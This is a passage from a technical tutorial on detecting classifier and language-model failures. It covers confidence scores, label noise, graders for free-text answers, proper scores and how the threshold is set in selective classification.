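| 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At x = 0, the input is probably from a known class, but the two known classes are equally likely. At x = 6, the class centred at 2 is far more likely than the one centred at −2, but a value of 6 is so unlikely under either that the input almost certainly belongs to a new class. A score based on the highest class probability rejects 0 and accepts 6, while a score based on the densities accepts 0 and rejects 6.

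Because of this conflict, a method designed for out-of-distribution detection can make a classifier worse at ranking its correct predictions above its wrong ones. When Zhu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with LogitNorm, one such method, a correct prediction received a higher confidence score than a wrong one in 79.6% of random pairs, compared with 84.9% for ordinary training with maximum softmax response.

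The main argument for the broad definition is that a wrong output does the same damage whatever its cause. If a hospital accepts a false diagnosis, the harm is the same whether or not the disease was on the classifier's list. Zhu and colleagues agree that a system should reject both kinds of input, and they write that a good confidence score should help to detect both. They also test their method under covariate shift, although their formal definition covers only inputs from the training distribution.

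The broad definition is coherent despite the two optimal rules, because it has an optimal rule of its own. A prediction is correct only if the input comes from a known class and the classifier picks the right one, so the probability of success is the product in the last column. If all wrong predictions are equally bad, the best rule accepts an input when this product is at least 1 − c. This rule rejects both 0 and 6 unless c is large. The product is hard to estimate because the designer seldom has examples of the new classes. Equation 2 is therefore the better definition of what the system should catch, and the distinction drawn by Zhu and colleagues helps identify which failures a given score misses.

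### Wrong and ambiguous true labels

Equation 2 depends on the true label, but in practice that label is what an annotator wrote down. Suppose the photograph with a score of 0.95 shows a cat and the classifier predicts "cat", but the annotator entered "dog" by mistake. Correcting the entry changes the failure label from 1 to 0, raises the accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8, and removes the only silent failure at a threshold of 0.75. An annotation error can also hide a failure. If the annotator and the classifier both label a fox as "dog", the failure label is 0 even though the prediction is wrong.

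Wrong labels matter more as classifiers improve. Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of a test set, independently of the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of the images, about 7.5% of the recorded failures are actually correct predictions. If it is wrong on only 2%, about half are. A good confidence score gives these correct predictions high values, so they count as high-confidence failures, the most serious kind of mistake in the test.

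Some images have no single right label. Jaeger and colleagues looked at the most confident wrong predictions in several of their tests. In BREEDS they found a bird in front of a monitor, a woman wearing a scarf over a poncho, and a vehicle behind a fence. Each picture contains objects from two of the classifier's classes, and the classifier predicted the one that the annotators hadn't chosen. Some CIFAR-100 images had the same problem, showing both fish and people. Jaeger and colleagues attribute these cases to ambiguous labels and not to the confidence score. They examined only three images per test, chosen for their extreme scores, so we can't tell from them how common such labels are.

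One remedy is to allow several true labels per image and to count a failure only if the prediction matches none of them. Another is to remove overlapping classes. Jaeger and colleagues removed one of the two groups of vehicles in CIFAR-100 because the two were hard to distinguish by meaning.

### Errors of unequal cost

The failure label is the same for every mistake, but mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one is usually worse than the reverse. Traub and colleagues therefore start from a general error function ℓ(ŷ, y), which assigns a non-negative number to each combination of predicted and true label. The failure label is the special case, known as 0/1 loss, in which ℓ is 0 if the labels agree and 1 if they differ.

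Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, describe a system that decides whether evidence supports a scientific claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They assume that wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly refuting one, since the claim may concern a treatment that does not work. If a false support has a penalty of 5 and a false refutation has a penalty of 1, three false supports have a total penalty of 15 and three false refutations have a total penalty of 3. Equation 2 counts three failures in both cases.

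Unequal losses also affect what the system should predict. Suppose a claim is true with probability 0.7 and false with probability 0.3. Supporting it has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and refuting it has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The system should therefore answer "refuted", although the argmax is "supported". In such a system, ŷ in Equation 2 has to stand for the system's answer, not the argmax.

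The system of Abdaljalil and colleagues chooses a label by a fixed rule instead of an argmax. A language model breaks the claim into conditions and marks the critical ones, and a second model compares each condition with the evidence. The system labels the claim refuted if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and supported only if there is evidence for all of them. The cost assumption therefore affects the predictions, but the evaluation still uses 0/1 loss. "Insufficient evidence" is one of the possible labels, so it can be right or wrong like any other answer. It is distinct from abstaining, which happens when the system's confidence score falls below the threshold.

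Traub and colleagues mention two more situations in which 0/1 loss is a poor choice, one of which is class imbalance. If 95 of 100 photographs show cats and 5 show foxes, a classifier that always predicts "cat" has only five failures, even though it never recognises a fox. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, weights a mistake on a fox 19 times as heavily as a mistake on a cat, so this classifier scores 50%.

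The other is segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline a tumour. If one wrong pixel made the whole image a failure, nearly every image would fail. Researchers instead use measures such as the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. A Dice score of 0.9 means the prediction is mostly but not fully correct. One can set a minimum score and call everything below it a failure, but this treats a result just below the minimum the same as a complete miss. A general error function preserves the size of the error, but it doesn't work with some measures of confidence scores, which require a binary label.

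### Free-text answers

Some language-model tasks fit Equation 2 easily. Abdaljalil and colleagues also test their system on biomedical questions that allow only the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe", which a program can compare directly with the true label. An open question has no fixed list of classes, so there is no argmax to take. The model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a whole paragraph, and all of them can be correct. A grader, often called a correctness function, therefore has to decide whether the answer agrees with a reference answer, and this decision gives the failure label.

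BLEU and ROUGE, two families of metrics from translation and summarisation research, count the words or word sequences that an answer shares with the reference. They can fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the answer's six words matches. The share of matching words is 1/6 in the answer and 1 in the reference, and these are commonly combined by taking their harmonic mean, which is 0.29. The correct answer therefore counts as a failure under any pass mark above 0.29. If the reference is instead the full sentence and the model answers "The capital of France is Lyon", five of the six words match, and the wrong answer scores 0.83. A second language model can also be used to judge the answer.

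The choice of grader can decide which confidence score looks best. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that BLEU and ROUGE disagreed substantially with each other and with language-model judges on widely used question-answering datasets. The paper also counts how often a method reaches the top three when someone deliberately picks the grader that favours it, and shows that this choice alone can improve the method's rank. A researcher could do the same without dishonest intent by trying several graders and keeping the one with the most promising results.

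Whether grading errors distort a comparison depends on how they relate to the confidence score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) considers the probability that a correct answer has a higher score than a wrong one. If the grader's errors are random and independent of the score, the paper concludes, they add noise to this measure but do not bias it. A short calculation shows in what sense this holds. Let A be the true value of the measure. If a share α of the answers graded correct are in fact wrong, and a share β of those graded wrong are in fact correct, the expected measured value is

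A′ = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(A − 0.5)

With α = β = 0.1, a score with a true value of 0.90 appears to have a value of 0.82, and a score with a true value of 0.80 appears to have a value of 0.74. Both values move towards 0.5, the result of guessing, but the better score still has the higher value. The order is therefore right on average, although a small test set may reverse it by chance.

Errors that correlate with the confidence score do not cancel out in this way. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* traces part of the problem to the length of the answer. Suppose a score multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, and each word has a probability of 0.95. "Paris" then gets 0.95, and the six-word sentence gets 0.74. A grader that counts matching words against the short reference also gives the long sentence a low grade. The score then appears to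 have detected a failure, but both the score and the grade are low only because the sentence is long. A score that does not depend on length and is high for the correct sentence looks worse by comparison.

The size of the distortion depends on how many answers the grader mislabels and, according to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, on how differently the confidence score ranks the mislabelled answers and the rest. A grader that is right 95% of the time can therefore be worse for comparing scores than one that is right 90% of the time, if the first errs mostly on long answers and the second errs at random.

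In a human evaluation of 450 answers, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* found that language-model judges agreed best with people and were the most suitable graders for this purpose. This is a reason to prefer them to word counts, but 450 answers cannot cover every subject and style. A judge may also make the same errors as the model it grades, particularly if both were trained on similar text. It would then accept the wrong answers that the model gives most confidently and record these silent failures as successes.

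## What must the confidence score do on correct and incorrect predictions?

Any function that gives each input a number fits Equation 1, even one that picks its numbers at random. To detect failures, the score must also be related to the failure label. Jaeger and colleagues require it to be high for correct predictions and low for incorrect ones. They don't need to set numerical levels for "high" and "low", and they don't, because the threshold can be adjusted to match the scores. Correct predictions only have to score higher than incorrect ones. How closely a score can meet this requirement depends on how much an input reveals about its true label.

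### The strict reading

Under a strict reading, the requirement is that every correct prediction scores higher than every incorrect one. If the threshold τ is the lowest score of any correct prediction, the system then accepts every correct prediction, because each scores at least τ, and filters every incorrect one, so there are no silent failures. Conversely, if some threshold accepts all the correct predictions and filters all the incorrect ones, every correct prediction must score higher than every incorrect one.

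The scores for the ten photographs do not meet this standard. The lowest score of a correct prediction is 0.50, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.50 if the system is to accept every correct prediction, but it then also accepts the failures at 0.95 and 0.70. To avoid all silent failures, the threshold has to be above 0.95, but then the system accepts only two photographs and filters five correct predictions. A score that met the strict standard would let the same classifier output all seven correct predictions and no failures.

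Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this ideal as a benchmark, the "perfect-ordering upper bound". For a classifier with accuracy a, the highest possible accuracy among accepted predictions at coverage c is

1, if c ≤ a

a / c, if c > a

Up to a coverage of a, the system can accept only correct predictions. Beyond that, only wrong predictions remain. In the example, the bound at a coverage of 0.8 is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. The actual scores give 0.75, because two of the eight accepted predictions are wrong.

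### Inputs with more than one possible label

Suppose a camera takes two identical photographs at dusk, one of a cat and one of a fox. The classifier predicts "cat" for both, which is correct only for the first. The strict reading requires a higher score for the photograph of the cat, but g is a function of the photograph, so any choice of g gives both the same score and fails the requirement.

The problem arises even without exact duplicates, which are rare. If 60% of the animals that could have produced a given dusk photograph are cats and 40% are foxes, the prediction "cat" is correct with probability 0.6. Nothing computed from the photograph can show which animal was there. A photograph from a sharper camera might, but it would be a different input.

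On a fixed test set with no duplicates, some function always satisfies the strict reading. It could list the inputs that the classifier gets right and give only those a score of 1. But making the list requires the true labels, and the list would not help with new photographs. A score may therefore happen to satisfy the strict reading on a particular test set, but a designer cannot guarantee this when the inputs do not fully determine their labels.

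### Ordering by conditional risk

A score can still reflect how likely the classifier is to be wrong on each input. Franc and colleagues express this with the conditional risk

r(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) ℓ(y, h(x))

where h(x) is the predicted label, ℓ is the loss and p(y | x) is the true probability of label y given the input x. Under 0/1 loss, r(x) is the probability that the prediction is wrong, or 1 − P(correct | x). For the dusk photograph it is 0.4 if the classifier predicts "cat", 0.6 if it predicts "fox" and 1 if it predicts "dog". The classifier's softmax output is only an estimate of p(y | x), and it may be a bad one.

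Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score "proper" if it always gives a lower value to an input with a lower conditional risk. For a confidence score the inequality between the scores is reversed:

r(x) < r(x′) implies g(x) > g(x′)

A proper score must differ between inputs with different risks, so rounding it to a few values usually makes it improper. Scores may also differ between inputs with equal risks, in any order.

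In this example, a classifier labels 200 inputs with known risks. It is correct with probability 0.9 on each of 100 "safer" inputs and 0.6 on each of 100 "riskier" ones, so its expected accuracy is 75%. The table gives the selective risk, which is the expected error rate among accepted predictions, for three ways of ordering the inputs. The last row shows the strict ideal if exactly 150 predictions are correct.

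| Order of acceptance | Coverage 0.5 | Coverage 0.75 | Coverage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer inputs first | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Random | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Riskier inputs first | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Strict ideal | 0% | 0% | 25% |

At half coverage, the best order accepts the 100 safer inputs and still has a selective risk of 10%, compared with 40% for the reverse order. The choice of score matters less as coverage rises and makes no difference at full coverage.

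Franc and colleagues prove that no rule based on the input can have a lower selective risk than a threshold on a proper score, at the same coverage. An exchange argument shows why. Suppose a rule with coverage ω accepts a group of inputs with risk r_A and filters another group with a lower risk r_B. Let each group make up a share δ of all inputs. If the rule filters the riskier group and accepts the safer one instead, its coverage stays the same and its selective risk falls by

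δ (r_A − r_B) / ω

In the example, replacing one riskier input with a safer one lowers the selective risk at half coverage by (1/200)(0.4 − 0.1)/0.5, or 0.3 percentage points. A hundred such replacements turn the worst ranking into the best.

No swap can improve an optimal rule. Any rule that no swap can improve must accept every input below some level of risk, filter every input above it, and take the rest of its coverage from inputs exactly at that level. Each input at that level adds the same expected loss, so all such rules with the same coverage have the same selective risk, which is the lowest possible at that coverage. A threshold on a proper score produces such a rule, with the coin toss described earlier if scores at the boundary are tied.

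The result holds for any fixed classifier, even one that always predicts "cat", because the argument doesn't depend on how the classifier chooses its labels. But the best order depends on the classifier, as the failure labels do. For example, a photograph that shows a cat with probability 0.9 is safe for a classifier that predicts "cat" and risky for one that predicts "fox". Franc and colleagues also consider a designer who can choose the classifier. The optimal choice is then the Bayes classifier, which predicts the label with the lowest expected loss for each input, combined with the same kind of threshold on its conditional risk.

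### The likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, approach the problem through hypothesis testing. For each input, the system has to decide between two hypotheses: that the prediction is correct, and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs among the classifier's correct predictions, and p_w(x) the density among its wrong ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, compares all rules that filter the same share of the correct predictions. Among these, the rule that lets through the smallest share of the wrong predictions accepts x if

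p_c(x) / p_w(x) ≥ γ

for a suitable threshold γ. Heng and Soh conclude that this likelihood ratio, or any increasing function of it, is an optimal confidence score.

Franc and colleagues hold coverage fixed, while the lemma holds fixed the share of correct predictions that the system filters. Both approaches lead to the same ordering. Let a be the classifier's accuracy and p(x) the density of all inputs. By Bayes' rule,

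p_c(x) = P(correct | x) p(x) / a

p_w(x) = (1 − P(correct | x)) p(x) / (1 − a)

Dividing one by the other cancels p(x):

p_c(x) / p_w(x) = [P(correct | x) / (1 − P(correct | x))] × [(1 − a) / a]

The first factor is the odds that the prediction is correct, which rise as the conditional risk falls. The second factor is the same for every input. Ranking inputs from the highest likelihood ratio to the lowest therefore ranks them from the lowest conditional risk to the highest.

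We can check this on the 200 inputs. On average, 90 of the 150 correct predictions and 10 of the 50 wrong ones are on safer inputs, so the likelihood ratio for a safer input is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The formula gives the same value, (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 3. For a riskier input, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that a prediction is less reliable than the classifier's average, but it can still be more likely right than wrong, since predictions on the riskier inputs are correct 60% of the time.

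Heng and Soh include both familiar and shifted inputs in the two densities, so their rule does not treat distribution shift as a separate case. The formula also shows that a covariate shift leaves the ideal ordering unchanged. Suppose a hospital receives a different mix of images from the one in training, but each image still has the same probability of each diagnosis. The accuracy changes, and with it the factor (1 − a) / a, but each image keeps the same conditional risk, so the order of the images stays the same. A proper score would therefore remain proper. In practice, scores are estimates, and they can be poor on images that were rare in the training data.

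One of Heng and Soh's methods estimates the likelihood ratio directly. They divide labelled training examples into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, and represent each example by the network's internal features. For a new input, let u be the distance to the k-th nearest correctly classified example and v the distance to the k-th nearest misclassified one. The score is log v − log u, which is high when the input lies closer to correctly classified examples than to misclassified ones.

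The formula follows from a standard way of estimating densities. If the k-th nearest example is at distance u in a space of d dimensions, the estimated density is proportional to 1/uᵈ. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then approximately d(log v − log u) plus a constant, which ranks inputs in the same order as the score. Heng and Soh prove that the score is optimal as the number of examples of both kinds grows without limit, with k growing more slowly. In practice, an accurate classifier makes few wrong predictions to compare with. The score is also optimal only among rules that use the network's features. If the network gives two inputs the same features, the score cannot separate them, even if their risks differ.

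### When the maximum softmax response is optimal

Maximum softmax response follows from the formula for conditional risk if one replaces the true probabilities p(y | x) with the classifier's estimates. Under 0/1 loss, the estimated risk is 1 minus the highest class probability. Heng and Soh prove that maximum softmax response is optimal if, for every input x,

P(correct | x) = max_k P(k | x, w)

where the maximum is over the classes k. In that case the score equals 1 − r(x), so it is proper.

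Heng and Soh describe such a classifier as "calibrated for top-1 correctness", but their assumption is stronger than ordinary calibration because it must hold for each input. Ordinary calibration requires only that, for instance, 75% of all predictions with a score of 0.75 are correct. Suppose the classifier's highest probability is 0.75 on each of the 200 inputs, and it is right on about 150 of them. It is calibrated in the ordinary sense, but because all the scores are equal, they cannot separate the safer inputs from the riskier ones, and no threshold gives half coverage.

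The assumption is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if P(correct | x) were always the square of the maximum softmax response, the classifier would be overconfident on almost every input, but the ranking would still be perfect.

Heng and Soh prove a similar result for the difference between the two highest logits. They add the assumption that all other classes together have a negligible probability compared with the second-highest. The odds of a correct prediction are then approximately

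p₁ / (1 − p₁) ≈ p₁ / p₂ = exp(z₁ − z₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities and z₁ and z₂ are their logits. A practical advantage is that multiplying all logits by the same positive constant multiplies every difference by that constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. The maximum softmax response can change its ranking in this case, as shown earlier with the probability vectors (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.48, 0.26, 0.26).

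The additional assumption fails for the second of those two vectors, because its third class is as probable as the runner-up and so is not negligible. If the vectors are the true class probabilities, the first prediction is slightly safer, with a 0.50 probability of being correct against 0.48 for the second. But the logit difference is ln(0.50/0.49) = 0.02 for the first and ln(0.48/0.26) = 0.61 for the second, so this score gives the riskier prediction much higher confidence.

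### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap at coverage c as the perfect-ordering bound minus the actual accuracy among accepted predictions. For the ten photographs at a coverage of 0.6, the bound is 1 and the actual accuracy is 5/6, so the gap is 0.17. The gap averages 0.14 over the ten possible coverages above zero.

Even the best possible score can't always close the gap. In the example with 200 inputs, accepting the riskier inputs first gives a gap of 0.40 at half coverage. Accepting the safer inputs first would remove 0.30 of this, but the other 0.10 would remain because the safer predictions are still wrong 10% of the time.

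For a finite test set, Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise is the average probability that even the best possible classifier would be wrong on the accepted inputs.
- Approximation error measures how much worse the actual classifier is than the best possible one on those inputs.
- Ranking error is the average P(correct | x) over the safest inputs, up to coverage c, minus the average over the inputs that the system actually accepts.
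- Statistical noise comes from the limited size n of the test set, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- A miscellaneous term covers incomplete training, distribution shift, tied scores and the error in setting a threshold from a finite sample.

For two classes, the paper's printed formula for the approximation error compares P(correct | x) with the probability of class 1. A flawless classifier would then have an approximation error whenever it correctly predicted class 0. Comparing P(correct | x) with the best classifier's probability of being correct matches the paper's description in words, and the bound still holds with this change.

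The sum is an upper limit on the gap and can be much larger. Suppose no classifier could do better than the example's on the 200 inputs. With the riskier inputs first, the ranking error at half coverage is 0.30. The Bayes noise is 0.40, because it is an average over the accepted inputs, which are all risky. The terms add up to 0.70, but the gap is 0.40. The bad ordering raises both terms, so they cannot be read as separate shares of the gap.

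Rabanser and Papernot tested the influence of the terms one at a time, first on artificial data made up of points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Adding noise made the crescents overlap and lowered accuracy across coverages. A simple linear classifier had a larger gap than a small neural network, and shearing, rotating or shifting the test points also widened the gap. Results on photographs were similar, with larger gaps for images whose labels annotators disagreed about, for smaller networks and for more severe image corruption.

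They also compared several confidence scores on three types of network. Rescaling the logits by a single constant, a common calibration method, brought the probabilities closer to the observed accuracy but left the gap nearly unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. Averaging can substantially reorder the inputs because it uses disagreements between the networks, which a single network's output does not contain.

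In a smaller experiment, they tested two of Google's Gemma 3 language models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice tests ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The score was the maximum softmax response on the answer's first token. The larger model had a smaller average gap on both tests, which they attribute to its greater capacity.

However, a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better ranking, because the gap also depends on accuracy. If the scores were random, the accuracy among accepted predictions would equal the overall accuracy a at every coverage. Integrating the difference between the bound and a over all coverages gives an average gap of −a ln a. The table compares this value with the published results.

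| Test | Model | Accuracy | Average gap | Average gap with random scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.37 |

For both models, the gap is a little over a third of the gap random scores would give. The larger model answers more questions correctly, but relative to this baseline it is no better at ranking its answers. In Jaeger and colleagues' terms, it improves failure prevention but not failure detection.

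Rabanser and Papernot also divided the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. For the smaller model, the average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. The second value is close to 0.368, the largest average gap that random scores can produce at any accuracy. They attribute the difference to Bayes noise, but low agreement may reflect the limits of the people and models as well as real ambiguity, because a difficult question can still have one definite answer.

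### Learning a score from labelled examples

A designer does not know the conditional risk, but can estimate it from labeled examples. Franc and colleagues describe two ways to do this for a classifier that has already been trained. The simpler way is to train a second model, using squared error, to predict the classifier's loss, which under 0/1 loss is the failure label. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average failure label for inputs like x, which is r(x). With enough data and a flexible enough model, the second model's output is a proper score.

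The other method from Franc and colleagues penalises bad ordering directly. For each wrong prediction, it counts the inputs whose confidence is no higher than that prediction's, including the prediction's own input. It then adds up the counts and divides by n². In the running example, the failures at 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40 have counts of 8, 4 and 1, so the penalty is 13/100 = 0.13. If the three failures had the lowest scores, the penalty would be (3 + 2 + 1)/100 = 0.06. Counts change in jumps, which makes them hard to optimise, so Franc and colleagues train with a smooth substitute. They prove that minimising the substitute's expected value also gives a proper score.

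Both methods learn only from whether each prediction was right or wrong. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, proposed a more detailed target, the true class probability. This is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label y:

TCP(x, y) = P(y | x, w)

In the earlier example, the classifier classified a photograph of a dog as a cat, with the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The maximum softmax response is 0.70, but the true class probability is 0.20.

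For a classifier with K classes, a prediction is always correct if the true class probability is above 1/2, because no other class can have a higher probability. It is always wrong if the true class probability is below 1/K, because the probabilities sum to 1 and at least one other class must have more than 1/K. Between these values, correct and wrong predictions can overlap. With three classes, for example, a prediction with a true class probability of 0.40 is correct if the other classes have 0.35 and 0.25, but wrong if they have 0.45 and 0.15. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap on CIFAR-10.

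They also define a normalised version, which divides the true class probability by the maximum softmax response. Leaving aside ties for the highest probability, this ratio is 1 for every correct prediction and less than 1 for every wrong one, so it satisfies the strict reading. Both versions depend on the true label as well as the input, so they do not contradict the earlier argument about dusk photographs. For the same reason, they are not confidence scores in the sense of Equation 1, and a deployed system cannot compute them.

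Corbière and colleagues instead trained ConfidNet, the additional network, to estimate the true class probability from the input. ConfidNet passes the classifier's internal features through five layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this number and the true class probability. The classifier stays fixed during this first stage. In a second stage, they fine-tuned a copy of the layers that compute the features, which leaves the classifier's own predictions unchanged.

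With squared error, the ideal output of ConfidNet is the average true class probability for a given input:

Σ_y p(y | x) P(y | x, w)

Ranking inputs by this average does not always match ranking them by conditional risk. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for two inputs, (0.51, 0.49, 0) and (0.56, 0.22, 0.22). The second prediction is more likely to be correct, with a probability of 0.56 against 0.51. But the average true class probability is 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.50 for the first input and 0.56² + 0.22² + 0.22² = 0.41 for the second. A perfectly trained ConfidNet would give the first input the higher score, so its score is not proper in general. The problem nearly disappears if the classifier gives almost all the probability to its predicted class, as overconfident networks often do. The target is then close to 1 for correct predictions and close to 0 for wrong ones, so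 its average is close to P(correct | x).

The experiments favoured the true class probability as the training target, although the failure label is better in theory. Corbière and colleagues used AUPR-Error, which is higher when a larger share of the filtered predictions are real failures. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet reached 49.9% when trained on the true class probability and 48.0% when trained on whether the prediction was correct. On CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the classifier labels every pixel, it reached 50.5% and 49.0% respectively. Corbière and colleagues suggest that the true class probability helps because it carries finer information about each prediction, which matters when there are few mistakes to learn from.

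ConfidNet also did better than maximum softmax response in all six main comparisons. The gain in AUPR-Error ranged from 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100 to 19.7 points for a small network on handwritten digits. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, the share in which the correct one scored higher was only 0.2 to 0.7 points greater with ConfidNet.

The scarcity of mistakes also affects which examples to use for training. A classifier makes few mistakes on its training data, so Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of the data instead. For the small network on handwritten digits, AUPR-Error fell from 57.3% to 33.4%, because the classifier was more than 97% accurate on both sets and the small held-out set contained few mistakes. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 95.6% on the training data and 66.0% on the held-out data, AUPR-Error rose slightly,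 from 73.7% to 73.9%.

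## How is the threshold set, and must the score be a probability?

A confidence score puts predictions in order, and the threshold decides how far down that order the system accepts them. Where to stop depends on what the user wants. Franc and colleagues compare three ways of stating the goal:

- The user sets a cost ε for each filtered input, relative to a cost of 1 for each accepted mistake, and minimises the expected total. This was Chow's goal.
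- The user sets a ceiling on the selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, and accepts as many inputs as possible without exceeding it.
- The user sets a floor on the coverage and minimises the selective risk.

The table applies all three to the ten photographs, whose failures have scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40. The last column assumes a penalty of 0.3 for filtering a photograph.

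| Photographs accepted | Threshold τ | Silent failures | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 3 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 2 | 22% | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 2 | 25% | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 2 | 29% | 2.9 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 1 | 17% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1 | 25% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 33% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0 | 0% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0% | 2.7 |

Accepting six photographs gives the lowest total loss, 2.2, with the one silent failure counting as 1 and each of the four filtered photographs as 0.3. Limiting risk to 20% also means accepting six, because every larger set has an error rate above 20%. A coverage of exactly 80% requires τ = 0.60 and gives a selective risk of 25%.

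If 80% is only a minimum, however, the user should accept nine photographs, because the selective risk is then 22%. The risk falls from 2/7 at seven photographs to 2/9 at nine because the score ranks a wrong prediction above two correct ones, which have scores of 0.60 and 0.50 and are added last. With a score that ranks inputs by their true probability of error, the expected selective risk never falls as coverage grows, because each added input is at least as risky as those already accepted.

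The goals also require different information. To use a cost, the user must express mistakes and filtered inputs in the same unit, which Geifman and El-Yaniv consider hard in many applications, such as an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. A coverage target requires no labels, since the user can count how many new photographs pass each threshold. A risk ceiling usually requires labelled examples.

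### One form of rule for all three goals

Franc and colleagues prove that the form of rule described for a fixed coverage is optimal for all three goals. The system accepts an input x if its conditional risk r(x) is below a cut-off γ, filters it if r(x) is above γ, and accepts it with some probability q if they are equal. Only γ and q depend on the goal. Minimizing the cost is the simplest goal because each input can be considered separately. Accepting x has an expected cost of r(x) and filtering it has a cost of ε, so γ equals ε, and both choices are equally good when r(x) = ε. Equivalently, the system should accept x when the prediction has a probability of at least 1 − ε of being correct, which is Chow's rule. With ε = 0.3, the prediction must be at least 70% likely to be correct.

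A risk ceiling λ applies to the average risk over the accepted inputs, so the system can accept some inputs whose own risk is above λ, as long as safer ones keep the average at or below it. The best strategy is to accept inputs in order of increasing risk until the average reaches λ. The cut-off γ for an individual input's risk is therefore usually higher than λ. For a coverage floor, the system accepts the safest inputs until it reaches the required share.

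Different goals can lead to the same rule, as with the 200 inputs from the previous section. Predictions on half of them are wrong with probability 0.1, and on the other half with probability 0.4. Under an error ceiling of 20%, the system can accept all 100 safer inputs and 50 of the riskier ones, because (10 + 20)/150 = 0.2. This rule has γ = 0.4 and q = 0.5. It is also optimal for a coverage floor of 75% and for a filtering cost of 0.4.

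The proof assumes that the designer knows the true distribution of inputs and labels. In practice, the designer has to choose τ using a confidence score and a limited number of labelled examples.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

The lowest threshold that keeps the error rate on labelled examples within a risk ceiling may not keep the true risk within it. The measured rate can be low by chance, and a search over many thresholds tends to pick out those where it is. Geifman and El-Yaniv add a safety margin in an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk. The user chooses a ceiling r* and a small probability δ, and the algorithm is designed to return a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds r* with probability below δ, over random draws of the labelled examples.

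The algorithm needs m labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, and proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the examples by confidence score and take a score near the middle as the first threshold.
2. Count the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, e.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound b on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise try a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range.
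5. After log₂ m steps, rounded up, return the last threshold and its bound.

The bound b is the solution of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is the probability of seeing at most e errors in n predictions if the true error rate is b. Any rate above b would make such a good result even less likely than δ′. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

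With δ′ = 0.05, one error among six accepted photographs gives a bound of 58%, so the observed 17% is almost no evidence that the true risk is below 20%. Even with no errors, we would need at least 14 accepted photographs to certify that the true risk is at most 20%. If 1,000 labelled photographs had the same proportions as the ten, with 100 errors among 600 accepted, the bound would be 19%.

The precision of a measured selective risk depends on n, the number of accepted examples, so a large test set does not help much if the threshold accepts few of them. Abdaljalil and colleagues show that, at a fixed threshold, the probability that the measured risk is off by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). For an error of 5 percentage points, this bound is 10% with 600 accepted examples, but with 60 it is above 1 and therefore uninformative. For this reason, they concentrate on moderate coverage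 in their evaluation.

Testing several thresholds raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of steps. With 1,000 examples there are ten steps, so δ = 0.05 becomes δ′ = 0.005. The bound for 100 errors in 600 then rises from 19% to 21%, and the threshold no longer meets a ceiling of 20%.

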